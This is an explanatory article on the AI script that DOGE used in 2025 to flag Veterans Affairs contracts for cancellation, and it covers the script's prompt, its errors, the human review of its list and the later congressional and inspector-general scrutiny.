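# DOGE's AI tool for flagging Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel, and its errors

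## How the VA came to use an AI script to review its contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script to help the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) choose contracts to cancel. The script used a language model, an AI system that generates text in response to text, to assess each contract from its opening pages. It labeled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", Lavingia's term for those fit to cancel. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and its results, and reported in June 2025 that the model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, and had flagged services that hospitals rely on. Lavingia concedes that the script made mistakes, but he and the VA both say that employees reviewed contracts before anyone cancelled them.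 The dispute is over how much the mistakes mattered, and whether a better script could have done the job or no language model should have been used for it.

### DOGE, the VA and its contractors

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, and Elon Musk ran it at first. Despite its name, it was an office inside the Executive Office of the President. *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's spending watchdog, describes three parts: a central office under an administrator, a temporary organization that expired on 4 July 2026, and a team inside each agency to advise on carrying out the DOGE programme.

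Accounts differ on how much power those teams had, which affects who is responsible for the VA's cancellations. In "DOGE Days", a blog post about his time there, Lavingia wrote that DOGE "had no direct authority" and that agency heads made the real decisions while DOGE took the blame. *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary*, which quotes the post, is skeptical of this claim. Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* adds that DOGE staff led layoffs at several agencies before those agencies had political heads. The VA did have one, Secretary Doug Collins. Formally, at least, Lavingia was right about contracts, because the executive order behind the review left cancellation to the agency head, "in consultation with" the DOGE team lead.

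The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it pays benefits to veterans. In March 2025 it had about 475,000 employees and a budget of more than $350 billion, according to Military Times (2025). U.S. Medicine, citing GAO, puts the VA's contract obligations for fiscal year 2025 at more than $78 billion, the second highest of any federal agency. The department's announcements in March 2025 put the number of contracts at roughly 90,000, a figure Lavingia also used, but its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica in June that there were 76,000.

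Cancelled contracts are hard to count because one contract can hold many separate orders. Officials call each order, purchase or change a contract action. The VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the department's internal watchdog, counted actions when it examined the cancellations in 2026. Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, reports that the office counted 435 terminations out of 2,210 actions reviewed, and quotes its caution that the VA sometimes ended part of a contract and kept the rest. Two figures for "contracts cancelled" may therefore measure different things.

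A June 2025 letter from Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, two members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), gives some idea of what the VA buys. Committee staff reviewed more than 650 contracts that the VA terminated between 20 January and 30 May. These included contracts for medical supplies, cancer registries, nursing home care, boiler maintenance, preparation for hospital accreditation and the conversion of a van for a veteran. The senators were arguing against the cuts, and cancelled contracts are not a random sample of the VA's purchases, but the list still shows how much of a hospital's work supports patients indirectly.

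The VA ended these contracts by "termination for convenience". Federal purchasing rules allow the government to end all or part of a contract because its needs or priorities have changed, without alleging that the contractor did anything wrong. A contractor who fails to deliver faces a different procedure, termination for default. According to GAO, a contracting officer sends a written notice stating when the termination takes effect, and the contractor then generally has a year to submit a settlement proposal. The settlement can cover costs already incurred, a reasonable profit on work done, subcontractors' claims and some legal and administrative expenses. A cancelled contract therefore saves less than its face value, sometimes far less, because the government does not get back what it has already spent and may owe more in the settlement.

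### The first cancellations

The VA began cancelling contracts before it had Lavingia's script. On Tuesday 25 February 2025, Collins posted a video announcing $2 billion in savings from contracts that he said paid for things like PowerPoint slides and meeting minutes. Federal Times (2025) reported that congressional staff heard the list included about 875 contracts. Davies and Natanson found from internal VA documents that the contracts also helped to cover medical services, cancer programmes, doctor recruitment and burials (*DOGE to cancel government contracts that help veterans, records show*). By Wednesday afternoon, the department had emailed its agency heads telling them to halt any terminations in progress.

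On Monday 3 March, the VA produced a shorter list of 585 contracts, drawn from a review of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. The VA (2025) valued the 585 at about $1.8 billion. Roughly half of that was already spent, which left about $900 million to redirect to health care and benefits. The department said that the career employees responsible for a contract could stop its cancellation if they thought it would do harm, but sources inside the VA told Military Times that officials had consulted key staff little or not at all.

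DOGE's role in this round is unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* noted that the announcement did not mention DOGE. But about 30 of the original 875 contracts appeared on DOGE's website, and ProPublica reports that DOGE was choosing VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia joined.

Lavingia arrived two weeks after 3 March, so his script cannot have chosen the 585 contracts. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's account of the investigation, could suggest otherwise because it mentions some 600 cancelled contracts and then immediately discusses the undisclosed role of AI in picking them. The VA's total in June was also nearly 600, and presumably most of those were the 585 from March.

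The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14222* (2025) set the deadline that Lavingia later blamed for the script's flaws. Trump signed it on 26 February, the day the VA halted its first round. It gave every agency head 30 days, until 28 March, to review all existing "covered" contracts and grants and end or renegotiate them where appropriate. If the VA had 90,000 contracts, it would have had to review 3,000 a day, including weekends. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could do this by hand, and that even with code "it's not really possible".

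The order was less strict than this suggests. It did not call for AI in the review. It excluded direct assistance to individuals and any spending that the agency head judged critical, and it let agency heads exempt other contracts in writing after consulting the DOGE team lead and the White House budget director. Collins could presumably have used those clauses to reduce the number of contracts under review. The VA also did not finish on time. In June, more than two months after the deadline, Kasperowicz was still describing the review as under way. Lavingia may have been under real pressure in March, but the department had more leeway than he did.

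### Lavingia at the VA

Lavingia had worked in software for nearly 15 years. He was the second employee of Pinterest and then founded Gumroad, a site where people sell digital goods they made. When Gumroad nearly collapsed in 2015, he laid off three quarters of its staff. He wrote on his blog that he kept the company going by "replacing every manual process with an automated one". He had no formal training in AI and no experience in health care or government.

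He had canvassed for Bernie Sanders in 2016, so he was not an obvious recruit for DOGE. But around 2015 he had applied to the US Digital Service, the government technology unit that Trump later turned into DOGE. He told NPR (transcript at The Public's Radio) that he had always wanted to write code for the federal government and that DOGE was the current way to do it. A friend knew an engineer at DOGE. After some conversations on the messaging app Signal and a few months' wait, DOGE offered him a post at the VA, where he became senior adviser to the chief of staff. A Fast Company profile, excerpted in The Jackpot's *Thanks to DOGE, Gumroad’s Founder Has a Second Job With the VA*, called him an "unpaid contractor" and quoted him on the impact he thought a technically minded person could have in government. He had hoped to work on disability claims, which took the VA 133 days on average.

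He started on 17 March, eleven days before the deadline. By his own account, he finished a first version of the script on his second day, using AI to help write the code, and spent his first week downloading VA contracts to his laptop and analysing them. Security rules kept him from installing Git or Python, two basic programming tools, on his government laptop, and for the script he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract. By his third day he was also compiling personnel data for planned layoffs.

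In late March, Lavingia put the script on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invited others to use and improve it. By his account, Musk asked a DOGE meeting how to improve the organization's public image, Lavingia asked whether he could publish the code he had been writing, and Musk said yes. VA contractors found the script and wrote to Lavingia to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them.

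He seems to have lost the job for speaking openly in an interview, which Fast Company published in early May. In it he said that the government "works" and that he had been hoping for "more easy wins". He was out the next day, according to his blog post. NPR reported that he lost access on 9 May. He learned of it from an email, and nobody told him why. He told NPR that he could think of no reason except the interview, and a VA spokesperson declined to discuss the matter with ProPublica.

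His best-known remark, that he was "pretty surprised, actually, at how efficient the government was", comes from the NPR interview. NPR's early web story misreported the context, saying he had found waste and fraud "relatively nonexistent". In the corrected version, Michigan Public's *Former DOGE engineer says he was 'surprised' by 'how efficient' the government* (2025), he says he found a lot of waste, minimal fraud and almost no abuse. He had built the script to find waste, so the remark does not amount to disowning the script.

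### How ProPublica got the code

ProPublica's reporters had the script before Lavingia would discuss it on the record. According to GIJN, a source approached Vernal Coleman, one of the three reporters on the story, with many internal VA documents, including a memo on how to automate the selection of contracts. The team asked the source for more and received an SD card containing the code and some of its results. Brandon Roberts, another of the reporters, spoke to Lavingia off the record while he still worked for DOGE. After his dismissal, Lavingia agreed to a full interview and explained the script, including particular lines of code.

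The reporters also showed the code and the flagged contracts to half a dozen experts in AI and government procurement, all of whom called the script flawed. To learn what happened to the contracts, the reporters looked them up on public contracting sites and then tried to reach people who knew what each one did. They confirmed at least two dozen cancellations this way, including a contract to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. ProPublica published two articles on 6 June 2025. One was about the tool, and the other reproduced portions of the prompt, the written instructions that Lavingia gave the model, with experts' comments.

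The evidence about the script itself is strong. Lavingia put the complete prompt on GitHub, where outsiders could check it, and he acknowledged errors when the reporters raised them. The evidence about the script's effects is weaker. Coleman described the output on the card as "at least some results of the first attempts" to run the code, so it may differ from the list that VA staff eventually received. The VA may also have cancelled a flagged contract for its own reasons, since it had picked out hundreds of contracts in February and March without the script.

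On 16 May the VA sent Congress a list of more than 445 contracts that it described as "terminated and closed", but Blumenthal and King found the list too full of errors to trust. A week after ProPublica published its articles, they asked the VA OIG to investigate. They wanted to know, among other things, what instructions Lavingia had received and which of the contracts he identified the VA had later terminated.

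## How the script judged a contract, and what it got wrong

The script sent each contract to the language model twice, first to extract basic facts, such as the vendor's name and the contract's value, and then to decide whether the contract was munchable. Lavingia wrote the instructions for both passes in ordinary English. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's republication of ProPublica's article on the prompt, quotes it at length, so readers can compare the model's answers with his instructions.

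### What the model had to work with

Both requests began with the same system prompt, the instructions that set a model's general behaviour. In it, Lavingia asked for short descriptions of who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited, then gave rules for cancelling. He told the model to spare electronic medical records and other health care IT that directly supported patient care. It should mark as munchable any diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) work, anything employees could easily do themselves, and "soft services", his term for administrative, data and consulting work. For IDIQ ("indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity") contracts, under which an agency places orders as needs arise, the model should "be more aggressive about termination" unless they covered core medical services or benefits processing.

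None of these instructions in the system prompt were useful on the first pass, when the model only had to copy down facts. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model, and that adding more instructions to fix a problem sometimes makes it worse. ProPublica doesn't trace any particular error to the system prompt, so the irrelevant instructions are a design weakness but not a proven cause of the errors.

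The bigger handicap was that, on both passes, the script sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. Lavingia wrote in a code comment that this was to stay within "token limits", tokens being the short chunks of text used to measure a language model's input. English prose averages about six characters a word, counting spaces, so 10,000 characters is roughly 1,600 words. ProPublica's figure of about 2,500 words is too high, and may have come from the number of tokens, which would be about 2,500. Either way, the model judged each contract on its first few pages, which ProPublica describes as containing only sparse summary information.

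The limit puzzled the experts, because OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use the VA's older model. That could explain why he limited a single request, but not why the script ignored the rest of the document. A program can send a long contract to a model in pieces and combine the answers, though this takes more requests and more time.

### The $34 million contracts

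On the first pass, Lavingia asked the model for ten items, including the contract number, the vendor, the contracting officer, a description, the total value, the value for fiscal year 2025 and the money still to be spent. He told it to write "Not found" for any item it couldn't find.

The script's instructions for describing a contract may have encouraged the model to guess. They included an example that expanded the phrase "custom powered wheelchair" into a full sentence with a supplier, maintenance services and veteran patients at VA medical centers. A complete contract might supply those details, but a model that has only the opening pages and is told to name the beneficiaries is liable to guess them.

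The model's most conspicuous error was to value about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. The worst of these valuations were nearly a thousand times too high, for contracts worth about $35,000. ProPublica calls them hallucinations, meaning statements that the source does not support, but at least some were misreadings of real numbers. Some contracts contained several dollar figures and the model picked the wrong one. Sometimes it had an outdated version of the contract with a misleadingly large amount, and sometimes it used a number that had nothing to do with the price.

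These causes explain why a value might be wrong, but not why the same wrong value came up so often. The model may have picked up a number that many contracts share. The standard federal form for buying commercial services has a box on its first page for the small-business size standard, the highest annual revenue at which a company still counts as small. For several kinds of computer service and equipment repair, that limit was $34 million. A model extracting a dollar figure from near the top of a document could easily return that limit instead of the price. ProPublica does not say where the number came from, so this is only a guess.

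The script could have used each contract's number to look up its value in USASpending, the government's public database of federal spending, instead of having the model extract it. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department under Obama, told ProPublica that DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would have been worth $37.4 billion together. The VA had announced earlier that March that all of its nearly 90,000 contracts were worth more than $67 billion, so the model's figures put over half of the total value in little more than one percent of the contracts. The comparison is rough because there is more than one way to value a contract. But the average contract was worth about $750,000 by the VA's own figures, and a different valuation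 method could not explain a gap that large across more than a thousand contracts. Even without knowing the VA's total, someone could have sorted the results by value and noticed more than a thousand identical entries.

The $34 million error need not have caused any wrong flags. In the published excerpts, the second pass used the contract's text again rather than the facts the model had extracted on the first, and Lavingia's rules for what was munchable hardly mentioned money. The model could therefore get a contract's value badly wrong and still classify the contract correctly. But the error would have mattered to anyone who used the list to estimate savings or to decide which contracts to look at first.

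The VA later gave Congress inflated contract values too, but these came from a dashboard it had built to track terminations, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog post on the inspector general's report.

### The rules for what was munchable

On the second pass, Lavingia gave the model a long set of rules. Their core was a scale of distance from the patient, to which he added several lists of services to spare or to flag. He told the model to mark changes to existing contracts "N/A" and leave them out of the classification. For everything else, the main rules were these:

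| Rule | What it covered | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Not munchable |
| Level 1 | Necessary consultants whose work the VA could not insource (give to its own employees) | Not munchable |
| Level 2 and above | Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" | Munchable |
| Insourcing | Work that employees could easily do, such as call centers, presentations, video production and basic IT support | Munchable |
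| DEI | Diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives, with no definition | Munchable |
| Soft services | 23 entries, including data management, recruitment, consulting and research | Munchable |
| Exceptions | 17 kinds of audit, inspection and review, including hospital accreditation and nursing home safety | Not munchable |
| Further examples of direct care | Medical procedures, drugs, prosthetics, wheelchairs, maintenance of critical medical equipment | Not munchable |

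The scale leaves a gap between Level 0, which is care itself, and Level 2, which starts at "multiple layers" away from care, because Level 1 covers only consultants. A company that repairs a hospital's boilers or sterilizes its instruments is neither a nurse nor a consultant, and it is hard to say how many layers separate it from a patient. Brandon Roberts of ProPublica told GIJN that the prompt had a "baked-in assumption" that only people like bedside nurses were directly involved in care, and that the model could not determine what the people on a contract did.

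Lavingia also left important terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits", "critical" equipment and therapies with "proven efficacy". In one line he asked the model to distinguish medical support from psychosocial support, but, as the public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy pointed out to ProPublica, he didn't say which to keep. In another he asked it to consider whether the price of a maintenance contract seemed reasonable, without giving it any prices for comparison. Jaquith said this was hard even for a human.

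Some of the rules contradict each other. "Healthcare technology management" is listed as something to flag both among the soft services and in the system prompt. But that is the usual name for the hospital department that inspects and repairs medical equipment, and "maintenance of critical medical equipment" was on the list to spare. A contract to service ventilators fits both descriptions. The IDIQ rules have a similar problem. Recruiting and staffing contracts were munchable, but bedside nurses were the prime example of what to keep, so a contract for temporary nurses fits both rules. The published excerpts contain no general rule for settling such conflicts. Lavingia headed one list "important exceptions", which suggests that it should take priority, but the list of soft services comes after it and is just as emphatic.

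Other entries look harmless unless the reader knows what they refer to. Lavingia listed "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services" as munchable. These are the routine tasks of a cancer registry, which finds new cases, summarizes patients' records and tracks their outcomes. He also listed support for initiatives "like PACT Act", the 2022 law that expanded care and benefits for veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic substances. The VA must carry out that law, though it doesn't have to use contractors for all of the work. ProPublica notes that Lavingia didn't tell the model which contracts federal law requires or how the VA works. Presumably this is also why the model flagged a core part of the VA's own procurement system.

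### Three contracts the model misjudged

One example ProPublica published is a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, the overhead hoists staff use to reposition patients, at VA medical centers, including three sites in Maryland. On the first pass, the model returned "not found" for every field, including vendor, description and value. On the second pass, it flagged the contract anyway, with the rationale that there was no evidence of essential medical procedures and that it was "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

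The contract describes the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" that need maintenance and inspection. This is very close to Lavingia's wording for the equipment maintenance he wanted to spare, so a model that had read the passage would have had good grounds not to flag the contract. It is unclear why the model found nothing. Contracts usually give a number and a vendor near the top, so the 10,000-character limit alone seems unlikely to explain it. Perhaps the script failed to extract readable text.

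The missing text would have done less harm if the model had been able to answer that it couldn't tell. On the first pass it could write "Not found". On the second, in the published excerpts, the only alternative to a verdict was "N/A", which Lavingia had reserved for contract modifications. The model therefore had to give a verdict even when it had no information about a contract, and it labeled such a contract unnecessary. A few lines of ordinary code would have prevented this by sending any contract whose fields all came back empty to a person for review.

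The model also flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. Its stated reasons for flagging one were that the contract was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that the VA could probably do the work in-house. These flags seem to conflict with the system prompt's instruction to spare health care IT that directly supports patient care, though it is debatable whether an office internet connection qualifies. The first reason is a fair application of Lavingia's Level 2 rule, but the rule itself was bad. The second reason is wrong because the VA still has to buy the connection from someone, even if its employees run the network. The insourcing list doesn't support that reason either, since its nearest entry is basic IT support.

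The model seems to have broken an explicit rule when it flagged the third contract. Lavingia's exceptions included "medical billing and coding compliance audits". The model described the services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing", but flagged them as a soft service because they were administrative. ProPublica presents this as one of many audit and compliance contracts the model flagged despite the exceptions.

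The model more likely had the exceptions and failed to follow them, since ProPublica had both the prompt and the results and treats them as belonging together. But ProPublica's copy of the results came at least partly from the first attempts to run the code, and Lavingia revised the prompt as he went. If he added the exceptions after those attempts, the model did not have them when it produced those results.

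### The results as a whole

Two of Lavingia's vaguest rules produced most of the roughly 2,000 flags. The model's explanations almost always mentioned "direct patient care", and about a third included the claim that VA employees could do the job. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because they involved work that Lavingia had listed as easy to insource. Very few flags were based on DEI, although it was a priority of the Trump administration and Lavingia mentioned it several times in the prompt. Procurement experts told ProPublica that DEI is unlikely to appear in the first few pages of a contract.

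Better wording would not have fixed the insourcing rule, because whether employees can take over a contractor's work depends on who is available and what else they would have to stop doing, and the contract includes neither. Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies how governments use AI, said that many of the listed services are cheaper to contract for, and that bringing them in-house could draw staff away from patients. Lavingia partly agreed, telling ProPublica that he didn't want cuts that would force the VA to hire a lot of people, "which currently they can't do because there's a hiring freeze". His prompt did not mention the freeze. The administration also hoped to cut about 80,000 VA jobs, and the department has not explained who would do the insourced work.

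Nobody has published an error rate for the script based on a checked sample. Calculating one would require taking random contracts from those the model flagged and those it didn't, asking people who know the work to judge each one, and comparing their judgments with the model's. ProPublica's examples show that the script made serious mistakes of several kinds, but reporters tend to choose striking cases. The VA may not have needed many of the other contracts on the list. The model may also have failed to flag some wasteful contracts, which a review of only the flagged ones would miss.

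### One-sided corrections

Lavingia tried to correct the model by adding clarifications to the prompt "based on past analysis errors", but each would make the model flag more contracts. The first classifies managing the life cycle of drugs, as distinct from supplying them, as munchable. The next does the same for backup administrative roles, and the last for extensions of renovation contracts unless they are directly linked to patient care. ProPublica found no clarification that addressed a contract the model had wrongly flagged.

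The section's numbering starts at 2. When ProPublica asked about it, Lavingia said the section probably came from a session in which "most likely a DOGE person" had complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. He supposed that he had disagreed with one of the suggestions and left it out. He was speaking from memory and didn't name the person.

Other parts of the prompt suggest that Lavingia may also have corrected some excessive flagging, though he didn't label it as such. Seventeen exceptions for audits and inspections are a lot to think of in advance, and the reminder about medical records software looks like something a person adds after seeing the model get it wrong. Even so, someone who mostly looks for contracts the model missed will keep broadening the criteria without noticing how many useful contracts are flagged as a result. Checking a sample of the model's judgments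 would have shown him both the contracts it missed and those it wrongly flagged.

### Lavingia's explanations

Lavingia blames the flaws partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He worked under the deadline and on the locked-down laptop, using a model that the experts consulted by ProPublica considered incapable of complex tasks. A newer model would probably have done better, since it could have processed whole contracts and might have applied the exceptions more reliably.

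But several of the worst faults had little to do with the model. Lavingia chose to extract contract values from documents when a public database held them. He gave the model no option to answer that it had too little information to judge, and he wrote rules that contradicted each other. The deadline is a better excuse for these faults, since he wrote the first version in about a day, though adding up the contract values would have taken him minutes. He has not claimed that the results were reliable. He told ProPublica that he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", and that he had expected VA employees to vet the list before anyone acted on it.

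## Did human review catch the errors?

Lavingia told ProPublica that he "just delivered" his list to VA employees, with the "munchable" contracts at the top and the others below. By his account, the script only sorted the contracts, and others decided which to keep. He said that VA staff later corrected the contract values the model had got wrong, and that the department ended no contract "without human review". He warned against following his code blindly, comparing it to an episode of *The Office* in which Steve Carell's character follows Google Maps into a lake.

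### The defence

In June 2025, VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz told ProPublica that the department based its decisions on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews by VA employees", meaning the career experts responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials. He called DOGE's vetting of contracts a "commonsense precedent". He said the VA would not end work that served veterans, or that it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan, and that the cuts "will not negatively affect veteran care, benefits or services".

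The best support for this defence is Lavingia's complaint that the VA ignored him. *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE*, a July 2025 New York Times article by Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine, reports that he identified more than 4,000 potential cuts and that nobody seemed to listen. "By the time that I got there, the power had shifted back," he told them. He had a reason to play down his influence by then, since ProPublica had already published its criticism of the script. But the VA's figures fit what he said. It announced 585 cancellations two weeks before he started, and in June it still reported a total of nearly 600. Even if it had reversed some of the early cancellations and made others in their place, it had not cancelled everything on a list of more than 2,000.

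His figure of 4,000 is about twice the number of flagged contracts in ProPublica's copy of the results. He may have run later versions of the script that flagged more, or counted contracts that he only wanted to shrink.

The defence has a weakness even if every review was careful, because the reviewers applied a standard much like the script's. Kasperowicz said the VA would typically end contracts that "involve services VA has the ability to perform itself", and Collins had told Congress much the same on 2 May. Lavingia's insourcing rule also marked work that employees could do. Someone who knows a contract can easily see that the model got its value wrong or mistook equipment maintenance for office work, but is less likely to overrule a claim that employees could take over the work when their own instructions favour the same conclusion.

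### Hours to respond

Most of the evidence of rushed review dates from before Lavingia arrived. VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had little time to argue for keeping contracts that DOGE picked out early in 2025, and one remembered having a few hours. An internal email, also from before the script, limited staff to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or about 40 words, to explain why the VA's health system needed a contract to fulfil its legal purposes.

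The worst day seems to have been Friday 21 February. That morning, a VA official sent contracting officers a spreadsheet of 800 to 1,000 contracts, according to Talking Points Memo's *More On the Vets Contract Purge At the VA*, written the following week. The official wanted to cancel all of them and asked for any objections by the end of the day. DOGE had apparently chosen them by an industry code for management consulting, which also covered many other kinds of work.

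The VA OIG's 2026 report supports much of this. According to Bureaucracy Times, officials received 1,049 contract actions that day and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval from deputy under secretaries and report back, a rate of about 95 an hour across the department. Some offices didn't finish. The director of the VA's Category Management Support Office told inspectors that senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

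This meant that the VA could cancel a wrongly flagged contract simply because nobody had defended it in time. If officials had instead been required to make the case for each cancellation, a contract that nobody had time to study would have survived. The VA had a questionnaire that asked whether a contract provided direct care, needed skills the department couldn't hire or was only administrative support, but the deadlines left too little time to use it properly.

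Staff found serious errors in February, but VA leaders didn't act on their objections until after announcing the cuts. Fahrenthold and colleagues report that staff objected to many of the proposed cuts and that leaders approved them regardless. Within two hours of Collins's announcement on 25 February, Steven Lieberman, the acting under secretary for health, wrote to senior officials and listed over 100 of the cuts. He warned of serious damage to clinical trials and of effects on cancer treatment and suicide prevention. "Please reconsider," he wrote. The order to halt terminations went out at 7:17 the next morning.

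It is hard to know how far this applies to the list Lavingia delivered a month later. The retreat seems to have made VA leaders more cautious, and Fahrenthold and colleagues say the leaders began to treat DOGE's targets as options. But the demands on staff continued. Bureaucracy Times reports that senior advisers and the VA's acquisition office issued at least 47 orders between February and June to justify, end, pause or reinstate contracts. The orders came on inconsistent lists that sometimes contained the same action twice, and the VA had no database for tracking them until April.

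No published account describes how staff reviewed Lavingia's list, including how long they had, whether they saw the model's explanations, and whether a contract was kept or canceled if nobody replied. Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't tell who made the final decisions.

### Congress asks for a list

Members of Congress tried to check the VA's account by asking which contracts it had cancelled. In May 2025, Blumenthal, King and Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, led colleagues in writing to Collins. *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts*, published by the House committee's Democrats, says the committees had made more than a dozen requests since February and VA leadership had replied that it "will not be providing a briefing on the issue".

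By then, the VA had sent its list of more than 445 contracts. The lawmakers found that at least 80 of them had ended under the previous administration, and that the government's official procurement database did not record some of the others as cancelled. The list also included work that seems to conflict with the VA's assurances about care. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), a Military.com article, highlights a contract for "Nursing Workforce Services and Project Management Support".

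On 10 June, four days after ProPublica published its articles, the three lawmakers held a forum on the cancellations. King said the forum should not have been necessary: "The simplest thing is to send us a list." Benjamin Ambrose, who had worked under one of the cancelled contracts, described fixing errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits, and said nobody was left at the VA to do that work. Scott Amey, general counsel of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, doubted that the VA had done the work needed to show that the contracts were wasteful. POGO's *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency* adds that some of the cancelled contracts had promoted efficiency.

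Some criticism of the AI tool went beyond the evidence. Government Executive's *Lawmakers demand review of VA’s AI-driven contract cuts* (2025) quotes Blumenthal at the forum objecting to the use of AI to "identify keywords in the contract that then result in wholesale slashing". This better describes the February round, when DOGE picked contracts by category and the VA cancelled hundreds at once. Lavingia's script asked a model to judge each contract's opening pages, and nobody has shown that mass cancellations followed.

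Blumenthal and King's letter to the VA inspector general, which the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee published, has a similar problem. It cites ProPublica's reporting as evidence that DOGE and the VA used AI while "cutting out meaningful input from VA career experts", but ProPublica's examples of rushed review all came from before the script. The senators did ask the inspector general to find out when and how far career experts took part, who approved the code, and whether the VA made contingency plans before it cancelled anything. Answers to those questions would have tested Kasperowicz's defence directly.

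By this time several counts of the cancelled contracts were in circulation, and later ones differed even more:

| Date | Count | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | 585 | VA | Contracts the VA said it was cancelling |
| 16 May 2025 | More than 445 | VA list, described by House Committee on Veterans’ Affairs Democrats | Contracts the VA called "terminated and closed", including at least 80 from the previous administration |
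| 10 June 2025 | 655 | Senate committee Democrats, reported by ProPublica | Contracts that federal databases showed as terminated for convenience between 20 January and 30 May |
| July 2025 | 1,667 | VA list, described by Bureaucracy Times | Contracts the VA said it had terminated or was terminating |
| September 2026 | 435 | VA OIG, reported by Mordowanec | Terminations for convenience among 2,210 contract actions reviewed |

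The committee's count of 655 is larger than the inspector general's 435, even though it stops at the end of May. The committee staff searched federal databases for every termination for convenience, so they presumably included routine ones that had nothing to do with DOGE. They may also have counted some that the VA later reversed.

Fahrenthold and colleagues report that by July the VA had removed from its list more than a third of the contracts it claimed in May to be ending. More than three quarters of the contracts on the newer list had no money left to save.

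### What the inspector general found

The VA OIG published report 25-03033-230 on 22 September 2026. Most of the detail in public accounts comes from Bureaucracy Times, whose tone is openly mocking, but Mordowanec gives the same totals. Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, also reports that staff worked to very tight deadlines and generally met the legal requirements.

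The 435 terminations were worth about $1.1 billion. The VA had reinstated the other 1,775 actions or never terminated them for convenience. The inspectors suggested that officials might have considered ending some of these before deciding to keep them. Four out of five actions survived, which seems to reflect well on the reviewers.

The July list makes that ratio much less impressive. Inspectors found that the VA had terminated only 366 of the 1,667 contracts on it and reinstated 17 of those. Roughly 1,300 of the rest had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps. An official told the inspectors that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". If those 1,300 are among the 1,775 surviving actions, reviewers could have saved at most about 475.

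The finding that the VA's contracting staff generally complied with the termination rules, despite working under pressure, is little evidence that they ended the right contracts. The government may terminate a contract for convenience without showing that the work was unnecessary, so an official could cancel an essential service while following every rule. Mordowanec also reports that officials said the terminations had "no negative impact", but that was their own assessment.

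Of the 267 terminations that the VA had settled, 150 cost the government nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total. In these cases, the VA therefore lost little of its expected savings to contractors' claims.

The report casts more doubt on whether VA staff could be relied on to correct bad numbers. In May 2025 the department told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when the true figure was just over $74 million. The VA's tracking dashboard caused this error, not Lavingia's script, but officials still passed on a value nearly 300 times too high. Inspectors found that the people compiling the lists "were unfamiliar with contracting and acquisition terminology".

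The totals were just as implausible. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the VA initially valued the contracts it had ended at $120.9 billion, almost twice the $67 billion at which it had valued all its contracts in March 2025. Other employees may well have corrected the values on Lavingia's list, as he says they did, but the VA has not published the corrected list, and its record with Congress is a reason not to take the correction on trust.

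The senators had asked specifically about AI, but Bureaucracy Times' account of the report doesn't mention Lavingia or his script, so it is unclear whether the inspectors examined the tool. The totals they published cover terminations across the department and don't separate out the contracts the script flagged.

### The flagged contracts that the VA cancelled

ProPublica listed at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA went on to cancel, which is the closest thing to evidence that the script's errors got past human review. Besides the gene sequencer contract, the list includes one for Columbia University to analyze blood samples for a VA research project, one to develop social media tools for recruiting nurses, and one to help measure and improve the care nurses provide.

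At least two of these flags seem to follow the prompt correctly. Lavingia had listed research and recruitment as soft services, which would explain why the model flagged the Columbia contract and the one for recruiting nurses. A reviewer looking for factual mistakes might not have found any. To reject these flags, the reviewer would have had to disagree with the rule or know enough about the work to see what the VA would lose without it.

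Two dozen is a minimum, because ProPublica's reporters had to trace the cancellations without a reliable list from the VA. The actual number of flagged contracts that were canceled could be several times larger.

Even a large overlap between the flagged and canceled contracts wouldn't show that the script caused the cancellations. In February DOGE had targeted contracts labeled as consulting or research, and Lavingia told his model to flag both. The two searches would have picked many of the same contracts even if nobody at the VA had opened his list. ProPublica gives no dates for the two dozen cancellations, so some may have come before the script.

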